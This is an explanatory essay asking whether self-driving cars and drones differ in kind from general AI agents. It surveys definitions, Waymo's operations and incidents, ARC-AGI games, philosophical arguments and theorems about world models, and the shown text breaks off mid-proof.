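# Do self-driving cars and drones differ in kind from general AI agents?

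## What the two kinds of system are and how to compare them

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones travel without a person at the controls. Engineers build each for one job, such as carrying passengers across a city or photographing a crop, and decide beforehand what counts as doing it well. A general AI agent is a program that can pursue many goals, including in surroundings its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers have proposed such agents for decades and have built some of what they proposed. Both kinds of system act on their own and now learn much of their behaviour from data, so the familiar contrast between a "hard-coded" robot and a learning machine no longer separates them. People still disagree about what does separate them, and about whether the difference is one of kind or only of degree.

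A driverless taxi's task is to reach an address without breaking traffic law or hitting anything, and this task stays the same however well its software handles an unusual road. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's taxis get help with an odd arrangement of traffic cones. The car's software can send a question to a human employee, who looks through the car's cameras and confirms which lane the cones close. The software uses the answer as one more piece of evidence and keeps driving. It can also badly misjudge a closed road. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Six days later, after another incident involving police vehicles, the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. CBS News' *California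 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games in which a program faces a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with a few keys to press and no text to read. The program has to experiment to find out what each key does, which changes on the screen matter and what counts as winning. It then has to apply what it has learned to harder levels, according to ARC Prize's announcement (2026). Unlike the taxi, which has to carry out a difficult task that people defined, the game-playing program has to discover what its task is.

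### The vocabulary

*Autonomy* means acting without a human directing each step. An *objective* is the measure of success that developers build or train a system to do well on, such as a game score or a penalty for harsh braking. A *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that determines the system's next action based on its goal and what it has observed. A *world model* is any part of a system that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

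These four fit together in a short piece of mathematics. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

which means that the policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each possible action $a_t$, and that these probabilities depend on the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far and on its task $g$. The world follows a rule of its own, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$: the next state depends on the present state, the action and the environment $e$. A world model is a learned estimate of that rule, or of some useful part of it. The objective enters as a reward $r_g(s_t, a_t)$ for progress on the task, and a generalist agent is a single policy that earns as much reward as possible on average over many environments and tasks:

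$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A driverless taxi fits the same formula. Its environments are the streets of a few cities, and its tasks are to reach given addresses. The formula makes the difference between the specialised system and the general one look like a difference of degree, since only the ranges of $e$ and $g$ differ. But Zhu assumes that someone gives the agent its task and its reward function, and notes that designing a good reward is an engineering problem in itself. In the unexplained game, the agent is given neither.

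Having a world model also does not distinguish general agents from driverless cars, since the cars contain them too. Zhu complains that researchers use the term loosely, for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and points out that a policy may contain a world model implicitly. He wants "world" to mean knowledge that can be reused in many environments, rather than a model of one narrow system built for one application. Under that definition, the comparison depends on how many environments a machine's model works in, rather than on whether it has one.

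A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own body, state, abilities or limits. It can be quite simple. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that classifies driving automation, gives the example of a car whose faulty brake pulls it to the left in slow traffic. The driving software detects the drift, corrects for it and keeps driving at reduced performance until the car is safe.

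An *operating domain* (engineers say "operational design domain") is the set of roads, weather, speeds and areas that makers design a vehicle for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer that wants a permit to name the domain and certify that it designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It is hard to see how a maker could certify the same for an agent meant to cope with surroundings that nobody listed.

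### Autonomous, learned and general

Autonomy, learning and generality are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A system is autonomous if it acts without a human, learned if nobody wrote its behaviour by hand, and general if it can serve many goals in unfamiliar settings. A thermostat is autonomous but neither learned nor general, since it only switches the heating on and off by a rule that an engineer wrote. A chess program can be learned without being general. Older programs judged positions by formulas that programmers wrote and some newer ones trained by playing against themselves, but either kind may be useless at everything except chess. A driverless taxi is autonomous and, in the leading designs, largely learned, but it isn't general because it only drives.

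*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives four systems rough grades from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals they can handle, and efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
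| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The taxi has the highest autonomy of the four systems but less generality than either language model. These grades are two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and the language models are several generations old. But the distinction between autonomy and generality does not depend on the exact grades. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, could translate, give advice and write code, but it needed a prompt from a person at every turn.

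SAE International likewise separates how much of the driving a vehicle does from where it can do it. At Level 4, the vehicle does all the driving within its operating domain and brings itself to safety when something fails. Robotaxis and the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport courses for decades are both at this level, though robotaxis operate in a far messier domain.

SAE would rather drop the word "autonomous". It reasons that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they run algorithms and obey their users' commands, and that a system that relies on outsiders for important functions should be called "cooperative". California's regulators use the word anyway, and define an "autonomous vehicle" by the levels in SAE's own standard. Waymo's cars do rely on people a little. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants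 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for some forty cars. They answer requests from the cars with advice that the software can reject, and nobody watches any car continuously. The taxi is autonomous in the plain sense that it acts without a human, but it does not choose its own ends, as the legal sense of the word requires.

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted programs that could do any intellectual work a person can, and one of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that machines would manage it within twenty years. After that hope failed, much of the field turned to separate problems such as speech recognition, where researchers could check their results and sell them. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production and operations. In 2000 Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form with AIXI,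 an ideal agent that could learn any computable environment but that no computer can run. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the phrase from around 2002, and "narrow AI" became the usual label for any system with a single well-defined task, including self-driving cars. The philosopher John Searle's distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI is about whether a machine has a mind, though writers often confuse it with the distinction between general and narrow AI. A more recent scheme by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise, rates skill and breadth separately, so AlphaGo is a "virtuoso" in skill but still narrow. The scheme's measure of breadth covers only non-physical tasks, so driving would not count towards it, however well a system drove.

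### Inventing a model, stating it and using it

The strongest claims for general agents are that they can invent a model of an unfamiliar world, articulate it and act on it. An agent invents a model when it forms concepts or rules that its designer did not supply. It articulates the model by stating it in words, code or mathematics, and acts on it by using it to plan. Suppose the game player presses a key and a blue square moves one cell, then presses it again when the square is next to a grey bar and the square stays put. If the player arrives at the rule "blue moves until grey blocks it", it has invented a small model. It articulates the model if it writes the rule as a sentence or code, and acts on it if it then picks a route around the bar before pressing another key.

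A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. A policy may contain an implicit world model that guides action well but that the machine cannot state. A language model can recite Newton's laws without inventing anything, because it learned them from text. Scores in the ARC games depend only on moves, so a program could in principle win them all without ever stating a rule.

The phrase "the designer did not supply" is also less clear than it sounds. In a learned system, few concepts come straight from a programmer. Some come from people who labelled thousands of pictures, others form inside a network during training because they help it fit the data, and a system may form a few more on the spot, after its makers have finished with it. The unexplained game requires concepts of that last kind. The player still has some concepts to start with, since the designers let their games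 draw on notions of lasting objects, simple geometry, everyday physics such as gravity, and other agents with aims. Whether a concept counts as invented always depends on what the system, or person, started with.

### Five respects for comparison

Because autonomy, learning and generality come apart, a single ranking of machines from narrow to general hides too much. Five respects do better.

1. Who sets the objective. Waymo decides what good driving is and the rider picks the address. Usually a person sets a general agent's goal too, as Zhu's formula assumes. The game player has to find out what winning is, but the designers fixed that before it arrived, and discovering a goal is different from choosing one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep their top grade for goal complexity for agents that can generate their own goals, and none of their four systems got it.
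2. How many goals the system can serve, and in what range of settings. A taxi accepts any address in its operating domain, which is a great many goals of one type.
3. Where its concepts come from: a programmer, human labels, patterns in training data, or the encounter itself.
4. What it represents of itself. The car with the bad brake represents a fault. A car that signals that it cannot get past some roadworks represents, thinly, a limit on its own ability. The harder matter is whether a system can find out something about itself that no engineer thought to list.
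5. Whether it can state its model. Waymo's remote assistants see a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, so the taxi does report on its surroundings. A picture of a scene is still some way from a statement of the rules by which the scene will change.

### What would count as a difference in kind

In this comparison, two systems differ in kind if one lacks a component that no amount of the same training would supply. They differ in degree if more of the same data and computing would close the gap. For example, if a self-driving taxi handles snow badly because it has driven in too little of it, and more snowy driving would fix the problem, the difference is one of degree. If the taxi's software has no input for any goal except a destination, it lacks a component that more driving would not supply, though the component might be easy to add.

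The recent history of language models provides a version of this test. Between 2019 and 2024, developers improved the models mostly by pretraining, which means having larger networks predict more text. Scores rose on many benchmarks but barely on ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. By the ARC Prize Foundation's account, models with pretraining alone still did poorly on it in March 2026, and scores improved when developers added lengthy reasoning before the answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. If that account is right, the older models' shortfall was a difference in kind, but one small enough for developers to close within a few years by building on language models they already had.

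The test is less reliable, however, when models have practised on similar tasks. The Foundation believes that newer models have also trained, by accident or design, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. If a model practises on enough similar puzzles, more of the same training can imitate the missing component, and the imitation fails only on tasks very different from those it practised.

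Numbered scales do not settle whether the difference is one of kind or degree, either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that generality comes in degrees, and their grades reflect that, but separate categories can be numbered too. They adapted their autonomy grades from SAE's levels of driving automation, which SAE insists are separate categories, not ranked by sophistication and with no fractional levels such as 4.7. Grading the taxi 2 and the language model 3 therefore leaves open whether there is a gap between them.

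## Philosophical arguments for a difference in kind, and the replies

Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several properties that could make a general AI agent different in kind from a self-driving car: having its own plan of life, having desires broad enough to apply anywhere, being able to cope with unforeseen situations, or being alive. Others think driving is a small part of general intelligence, or that nobody needs a general agent. Few of these arguments directly compare a self-driving car with a general AI system. Several distinguish all existing machines from something else, which limits how much they can settle about this question.

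### A life-plan of one's own

Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter on the ethics of AI, separates two meanings of "autonomous". Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are autonomous in a mild sense, because people hand them control within their domains of operation. The rogue superintelligence that people fear would be autonomous in a stronger sense, because it would act on goals it had generated itself. Wheeler's premises are that only a fully autonomous agent could be that kind of threat, and that full autonomy requires the ability to form a life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. Driverless cars lack this ability, so they are not autonomous in the stronger sense. He adds that nobody can sensibly blame the car itself for a crash.

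This sounds like a difference in kind, but the best reply to it is in the same chapter. Wheeler builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who broke autonomy down into three aspects of control:

- how far an agent's own past has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
- how far those mechanisms arose from within, as a flock forms when simulated birds each follow a few local rules about distance and speed, with no overall plan;
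- how far the agent can reflect on its mechanisms and change them.

Wheeler treats these as the axes of an "autonomy space" in which a system can stand higher or lower. He thinks they fall short of a life-plan but sees no reason why further mechanical features could not extend the space. A life-plan depends on what philosophers call pro-attitudes, the desires, values and beliefs that lead an agent to favor some things over others. Some neuroscientists and ethicists propose that the brain revises these attitudes by Bayesian inference, which adjusts the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. AI researchers have used this method for decades. On this account, the car and the fully autonomous machine differ only in degree. Wheeler leaves open what would make a plan the agent's *own* and whether that takes consciousness. If it does, they might differ in kind.

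Boden's axes also don't separate the taxi from a language model. She values learning because agents with different histories come to behave differently, but cars that run the same software share one history, and so do copies of the same language model. A general agent, as defined here, has to be able to pursue many goals, but people can supply those goals, so it doesn't need a life-plan. Wheeler's distinction is about who sets the objective, and the taxi and most general models are alike in that respect.

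One of his reasons for doubting learned systems is now weaker. He cites a DeepMind project in which one design learned 49 Atari games, but only because the researchers retrained the network from scratch for each game. A network that learned the games in sequence forgot the earlier ones. This seemed to limit how many things one network could do, but ChatGPT-3.5 could do a wide range of tasks, which showed that the limit did not hold for language.

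### Desires that cannot widen themselves

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* offers a tighter argument about why AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could not become a general agent by getting better at chess. It uses "desire" in a thin sense. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, and no feeling is necessary, so even a thermostat has a desire of a sort. The argument runs:

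1. Action takes both beliefs, which represent the world, and desires, which give the agent something to aim at.
2. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are "productive", which means that they can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations.
3. Experience can correct a belief, but new desires come only from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
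4. A desire confined to one domain cannot produce a desire that reaches beyond it.
5. So a specialised machine cannot turn itself into a general agent.

A rabbit's hunger produces different desires in different places. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, it wants to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire produces only moves on a digital board. If the program wanted to win chess matches in the ordinary sense, it would try to talk people into playing. A machine that wanted as many paper clips as possible might take up chess if it came to believe that beating AlphaZero would get it more paper clips, but AlphaZero could not come to want paper clips as a way to win at chess. This argument is directed against a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful search process becomes an agent without anyone intending it.

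The paper considers the objection, relevant to cars, that although AlphaZero operates only within a model of a game, a machine in the real world might widen its aims as it learns. For example, a robot lawnmower that found that sticks from a tree jammed its blades might come to want the tree gone. The paper replies that the mower's desire is narrower than this assumes. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but its actual instruction may be closer to "turn when you bump into something".

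The fourth step looks open to counterexamples. Someone who wants one particular house may come to want money, and the desire for money directs behaviour in almost every situation. A defender can answer that the desire for the house was productive all along, since with the right beliefs it could have directed all that behaviour. But if everything a desire could lead to counts towards its productivity, then it is true more or less by definition that no desire can produce a more productive one. The argument then depends mainly on the claim that the machine's desire was narrow to begin with.

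For a taxi, that depends on how one describes the desire. A desire to "reach the address without hitting anyone" could in principle direct all sorts of behaviour, including campaigning for wider roads, whereas a desire to "choose the best-scoring path from this set" directs very little. The paper's rule is to attribute whatever desires best predict what the machine does, so which description fits depends on how the car behaves far from the situations it trained on. The evidence so far favours the narrow description, since a taxi that meets a closed road asks for help or makes a mistake and doesn't try to get the roads changed.

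Language models make the argument less reassuring. Their developers trained them to predict text, which seems as narrow an objective as winning at chess, yet the models can work towards goals that a user types in. The paper's third step allows for outside influences, and training is one, so this does not strictly contradict the paper. But it shows that the outside influence need not be an engineer who sets out to install broad desires.

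The remaining difference is one in kind, in the sense that matters here, because the taxi lacks a component that more driving would not supply. The paper says that agency is a matter of degree, with the thermostat near the bottom and a dog well above it, and that an engineer could build a general agent on purpose. It doesn't claim that the components themselves come in two sorts.

### Automation and adaptation

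François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the original ARC puzzles, uses self-driving as his main example in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. By "cognitive automation" he means putting human abstractions into software that does tasks people used to do. Programmers can do this by writing rules or by fitting a curve to many labelled examples, so a car that learned to drive is as much an automaton as one that runs on hand-written rules. "Cognitive autonomy" would be an artificial mind that set its own goals and adapted to circumstances its creators had not foreseen.

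Chollet defines intelligence as adaptation to unknown unknowns over an unknown range of tasks. Automation, at its best, handles known unknowns on known tasks. He argues that present AI will not grow into autonomy, because improving automation produces better automation, just as improving clocks produces better clocks and not a time machine. As evidence, he cites the cost of self-driving cars. The industry had spent about $100 billion in ten years, roughly half the price of the Apollo programme after inflation, and when he wrote, its driverless cars could handle a controlled subset of driving situations in San Francisco and Phoenix. He says the companies got there through years of engineering and millions of lines of human-written code, and that more data alone would not have been enough.

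Self-driving cars have since come to rely more on machine learning, but this doesn't affect the argument, because curve-fitting already fell under automation. But its notion of "autonomy" combines setting one's own goals, adapting to the unforeseen, and existing for one's own sake. A program that worked out one of the unexplained ARC games would adapt to something new to it without choosing its own goals or having any stake in the result. Such a program is the sort of general agent at issue, yet it doesn't clearly fit either of Chollet's two categories.

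The boundary between known and unknown unknowns is also blurry. Waymo's engineers surely expected odd lane closures but could not have foreseen each arrangement of cones. Whether a given arrangement was "planned for" depends on how broadly one describes the plan. Chollet himself ranks driverless-car companies along a "generality curve", so he describes their generality as a matter of degree.

His argument is stronger when he treats adaptability as something to measure. If he is right, a system given more of the same training should still fail at tasks unlike those it practised. The history of ARC-AGI-1 partly supports him, since larger language models did poorly on it until developers added a long reasoning stage. The improvement that followed counts against the stronger claim that autonomy will remain science fiction for the foreseeable future, unless it came entirely from practice on similar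 puzzles.

### Living things and small worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology and reaches the broadest conclusion of these arguments. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is well defined, with a starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible steps between them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems are not defined in advance, so anyone living there has to decide what the problem is before trying to solve it.

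Jaeger holds that general intelligence includes setting one's own goals and making definite problems out of vague situations. Both require that some things matter to the system and others don't. Things matter to an organism because it has to keep manufacturing itself or die. People give an algorithm its target, data format and sensors, and it can sit in storage indefinitely without harm, so nothing matters to it. Jaeger concludes that no algorithm on today's kind of computer will be generally intelligent, however large it grows.

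He supports this with a regress argument. A program that searches for what is relevant in a situation needs a limited set of possibilities to search. To limit the set, it must already know what is relevant, and finding that out is a new search problem with the same difficulty. A bacterium avoids the regress because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

If all this is right, the difference in kind lies between organisms and everything that engineers have built, not between driverless cars and general AI models. Jaeger describes a self-driving car's software as a model of traffic and a language model as a model of language, and says that both act only on behalf of the people who made or use them. In his view, putting the software in a robot body wouldn't change this, because people would still have to supply the sensors and the rules that encode their signals.

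The blog The Deep Dish argues for a related view. It says a language model has no blood pressure or temperature to keep within bounds, so its mistakes don't harm it and it has no reason to act unprompted. Following the physicist David Deutsch, the blog also defines creativity as the ability to produce new explanations, and argues that a system either has this ability or lacks it. On this view, a system that can explain one thing can in principle explain anything explicable. This is a claim of a difference in kind, but unlike Jaeger's, it allows a sufficiently inventive machine to qualify, though according to the blog current methods won't produce one.

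Some of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. *Agency from a causal perspective* counts bacteria, football teams and policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) as agents, because they share basic features such as the freedom to choose among options. *Agency is not a natural kind* raises the possibility that the word covers many traits with no single underlying nature. That seems likely, given that Wheeler requires an agent to have a life-plan, Jaeger requires a metabolism, and the AlphaZero paper's criteria are so minimal that a thermostat meets them.

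A more damaging reply is that natural selection, not the bacterium's own choice, gave it the mechanism for preferring food to poison. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes selection pressure as a kind of programmer. If an external process can give a bacterium goals that count as its own, Jaeger needs a further reason why training could not do the same for a machine. A reader whose comment appears in The Deep Dish argued that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning would select for agency and creativity because they are useful for the problems people want solved, just as evolution selected for them in humans.

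Jaeger's further reason is that a cell's "software" builds the "hardware" that reads it, including the membrane and receptors through which the cell meets the world, whereas engineers deliberately keep the two apart in computers. He grants that programs can simulate self-producing systems, but he expects the simulations to leave something out. The contrast between cells and chips is real, but he doesn't establish that a system must build its own sensors to work out what matters in an unfamiliar place. A person with a camera implant in place of an eye has a sensor that somebody else made, and presumably still decides what is worth looking at.

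### Driving as a lower bound

Those who see a difference of degree often start from the fact that people can both drive and do nearly everything else. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive at least as well as a person. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as an estimate for cars that could drive on any road without help, and concluded that human-level general AI was at least that far off. He explained in the comments that the abilities of such an AI strictly include those needed for driving, so it cannot arrive before the cars do. He also clarified that he had not said the cars must wait for general intelligence, and that he was unsure whether driving on any road would require it.

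Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on AI for driving, has used self-driving as a case study for general AI. This makes sense only if the two have enough in common that we can learn about one from progress in the other.

When Brooks wrote, every experimental driverless car on public roads had a human minder aboard. Waymo's commercial fleet now runs without one, even though the cars lack general intelligence. Companies have also built general models that write code, translate and reason about pictures but were not built for driving, so each ability has appeared without the other.

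None of this refutes Brooks's inference. He was talking about driving on any road, and Waymo's cars stay within an operating domain that currently excludes California's freeways. He could also deny that a general model has human-level intelligence until it can drive. But it does undermine the idea that intelligence is a single scale with driving near the bottom. Chess was an earlier example. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Bostrom observed that a special-purpose algorithm was enough for great chess, though one might have expected it to require abstract concepts and flexible planning. The fact that general intelligence would include an ability doesn't show that a machine with that ability is partway to general intelligence. A pocket calculator's abilities are a subset of a mathematician's, but improving the calculator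 doesn't produce a mathematician.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) strengthen the view that the difference is one of degree by rejecting a single scale of intelligence. They call a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. This ability varies by degree along an enormous number of dimensions, and there is no neutral way to weigh them into one score. A self-driving car could not submit a legal move if shown a chessboard, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. Both are narrower than people by almost any measure. But people also fail in most of the universe, including the deep sea and interstellar space, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unfair to fault a machine for failing outside the setting it depends on.

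This accounts well for self-driving taxis that cannot talk and language models that were not built to drive. But it leaves open whether a difference in breadth comes from a difference in machinery. Breadth of performance is a matter of degree on any account, yet one system can serve fewer goals than another because it lacks a part, such as any input for a goal other than a destination.

### Services in place of a general agent

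Perhaps the comparison matters less than it seems, because nobody needs a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people want AI to get tasks done, and that a large collection of bounded services, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", could eventually do any task if one of the services developed new ones. General capability therefore does not require a single agent with general goals. A driverless taxi could be one of these services. If a city wanted self-driving snow-ploughs, a development service would produce a system to drive them, and the taxi's system would not need to learn ploughing.

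Drexler also distinguishes a system's knowledge from its task. His example is translation, which improves with broad knowledge of the world while the task stays bounded. The same could hold for driving. A car might contain a model that recognises a funeral procession, a film set and a burst water main, and still do nothing except drive. Its knowledge would then be far more general than its goals, so evidence of general knowledge would not be evidence of general goals.

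The standard objection is that agents will outcompete tools. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) supports this by arguing that solving a problem requires someone to identify and initiate the plans and sub-goals that lead to the goal. Users often cannot specify all of these beforehand, especially when they are unsure what they will encounter, whereas an agent needs only the end goal. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes Drexler's model to suggest that advanced AI need not be agentic, but adds that there may be pressures towards agency.

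Drexler holds that general agents offer "no compelling value" over services, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He allows for agents, but as one kind of product among others. The strength of this reply seems to depend on the job. Driving is a fixed, well-understood task, and a taxi gains nothing from being able to choose a different one. In a game that comes with no explanation, nobody can order the right service beforehand, because much of the work is finding out what the task is. A development service that investigated the game, worked out what counted as winning and then trained a player would do everything a general agent does. The disagreement would then be about how to arrange the parts and who supervises them.

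### Goals that survive a change of concepts

In an April 2023 essay, the writer Sarah Constantin argued that real agency requires three things. An agent needs a model of the world, so that its goals are about things and not just about its inputs. It needs causal inference, to distinguish what its actions would cause from what merely tends to happen alongside them. And its goals have to survive a change in its concepts. A child who wants to look after the family's "fish" can still want to after learning that the animal is a newt, but a machine whose goal is defined by the category "fish" may have nothing left to pursue. Constantin thought nobody knew how to build a machine that met all three requirements, so dangerous general agents were a long way off.

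A driving system's objective depends on its concepts, so a rule that protects pedestrians works only as well as the system's concept of a pedestrian. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Wheeler recounts that in the six seconds before impact, the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Misclassification was only part of the cause. About a second before the collision, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic stops.

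Critics answered Constantin on each requirement. On causation, they pointed out that a program can learn without a robot by intervening in video games, which are cheap and plentiful. On concepts, Constantin had observed that a chess engine trained on one board notation could not use another. Critics replied that engineers can connect the engine to a vision network so that it can play from photographs. Her defenders fairly answered that this joins two systems with human-written code, and that the engine itself has learned nothing about photographs. On agency in general, some critics argued that a language model already has the capacity and shows it when a prompt calls for planning. Others replied that a prompt can only draw out a capacity the model already has, and that a model without it will do the task badly.

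In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin no longer stands by the essay as written. She still thinks the models of the time lacked some ingredients of a full mind, but she no longer thinks those ingredients are out of reach. She expects the industry to create full minds sooner or later, because she had underrated how much money and talent would go into hard, unfashionable approaches, including robots. She thinks mastery of the physical world has to come through interacting with it and not from text alone. She also still suspects that goal-seeking in humans and other mammals involves something special that those models did not have, perhaps including awareness of one's own existence.

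### Which arguments evidence could check

Wheeler's distinction is a classification and predicts little about what a machine will be able to do. The claim that agents need something at stake is similarly hard to test, because a defender could say that a machine had nothing to lose even if it did everything an agent does. Jaeger's argument has the same problem, since he can describe any success as mimicry. But he also says that algorithms cannot compete with people on tasks that require changing frames or handling ill-defined problems, and performance on those tasks can be tested. The remaining arguments also include claims that observers could find to be false.

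| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* | Skill at one task never widens a machine's goals | A specialised system that takes up goals outside its domain with no new outside influence |
| Chollet | More automation does not bring adaptation to the unforeseen | A program that masters unfamiliar tasks without practice on similar ones |
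| Jaeger | Algorithms cannot work out for themselves what matters in an ill-defined situation | A program that does so as well as people, with no hint about what to attend to |
| Brooks | Human-level general AI will not arrive before cars that can drive anywhere | A system that equals people at nearly everything else but cannot drive |
| Drexler | Bounded services will meet demand without general agents | Customers who replace sets of bounded tools with one general agent |
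| Constantin's 2023 essay | Machines lose their goals when their concepts change | A system that revises its concepts and still pursues the same goal |

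## What has been proved about agents and world models

Constantin's first requirement for real agency was a model of the world, and several of the other arguments also assume that a capable agent must have one. Whether this is true is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have proved several theorems about it, most of them since 2024. The theorems are more exact than the philosophical arguments but cover narrower questions.

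### Brooks and the good regulator

In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines can do without models because the world is its own best model, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In his view, a robot can always look again, so intelligent behaviour can come from a tight loop of sensing and acting, with no internal description of the surroundings.

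Two decades earlier, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had published a theorem under a title that states the opposite, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't support the slogan. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby interpreted that rule as a model. But the rule may assign the same action to every state, like a heater that stays on whatever the temperature, and it would be odd to call such a heater a model of the room. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators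 that are not "unnecessarily complex". They also point to simulated creatures from artificial-life research that do their tasks without any apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues then prove a version that does cover every good regulator, but it uses a weaker idea of what a model is. Their agent has an internal state, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer picks a "good set" of situations, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of situations that the agent never leaves once it is in one of them. For each internal state, the observer can then list the outside conditions that occur with it in that group. If the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 °C, the observer can treat "heater on" as a belief that the temperature lies in that range. They prove that such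 beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after each action and reading, the new belief covers everything that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

This holds for agents with poor senses and for organisms that regulate their own bodies. It also holds for a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue. Because trivial models count, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always start by building a model. For the same reason, their theorem can't distinguish a self-driving taxi from a general agent. Both have models in this sense, and a good part of each model comes from the observer's decision about what the machine is for.

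### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues set stricter requirements for both the model and the agent. Their world model estimates how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. These estimates must be close to the true probabilities, so much less depends on the observer.

The environment has a finite set of states and actions, with a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, a delivery drone hovering above its dock ($s$) tries to land ($a$) and locks into the dock ($s'$) with probability $P_{ss'}(a) = 0.8$. The probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out a drone that could destroy itself in a bad landing, and it is a serious restriction for driving.

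The simplest goal is to reach some state, or take some action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain, in which the agent must achieve each sub-goal before it moves on to the next. The number of sub-goals is the chain's *depth*, $n$. Goals can also be alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

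The agent is a policy of the same form as in Zhu's formula. It need not be perfect. It has a *failure rate* $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ succeeds}).$$

If the best possible policy could complete a task half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must complete it at least 45 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent. They also don't require it to have consistent preferences, a requirement of many older theorems about rational choice.

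Theorem 1 is that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the numbers. Suppose someone orders the drone either to flash a green light and then make five landing attempts of which at most $k$ succeed, or to flash a red light and then make five attempts of which more than $k$ succeed. The drone returns to its hover between attempts. It can't fail a landing on purpose, because the order fixes the action and leaves the outcome to chance. Its one decision is which colour to flash, and the better colour depends only on $P$.

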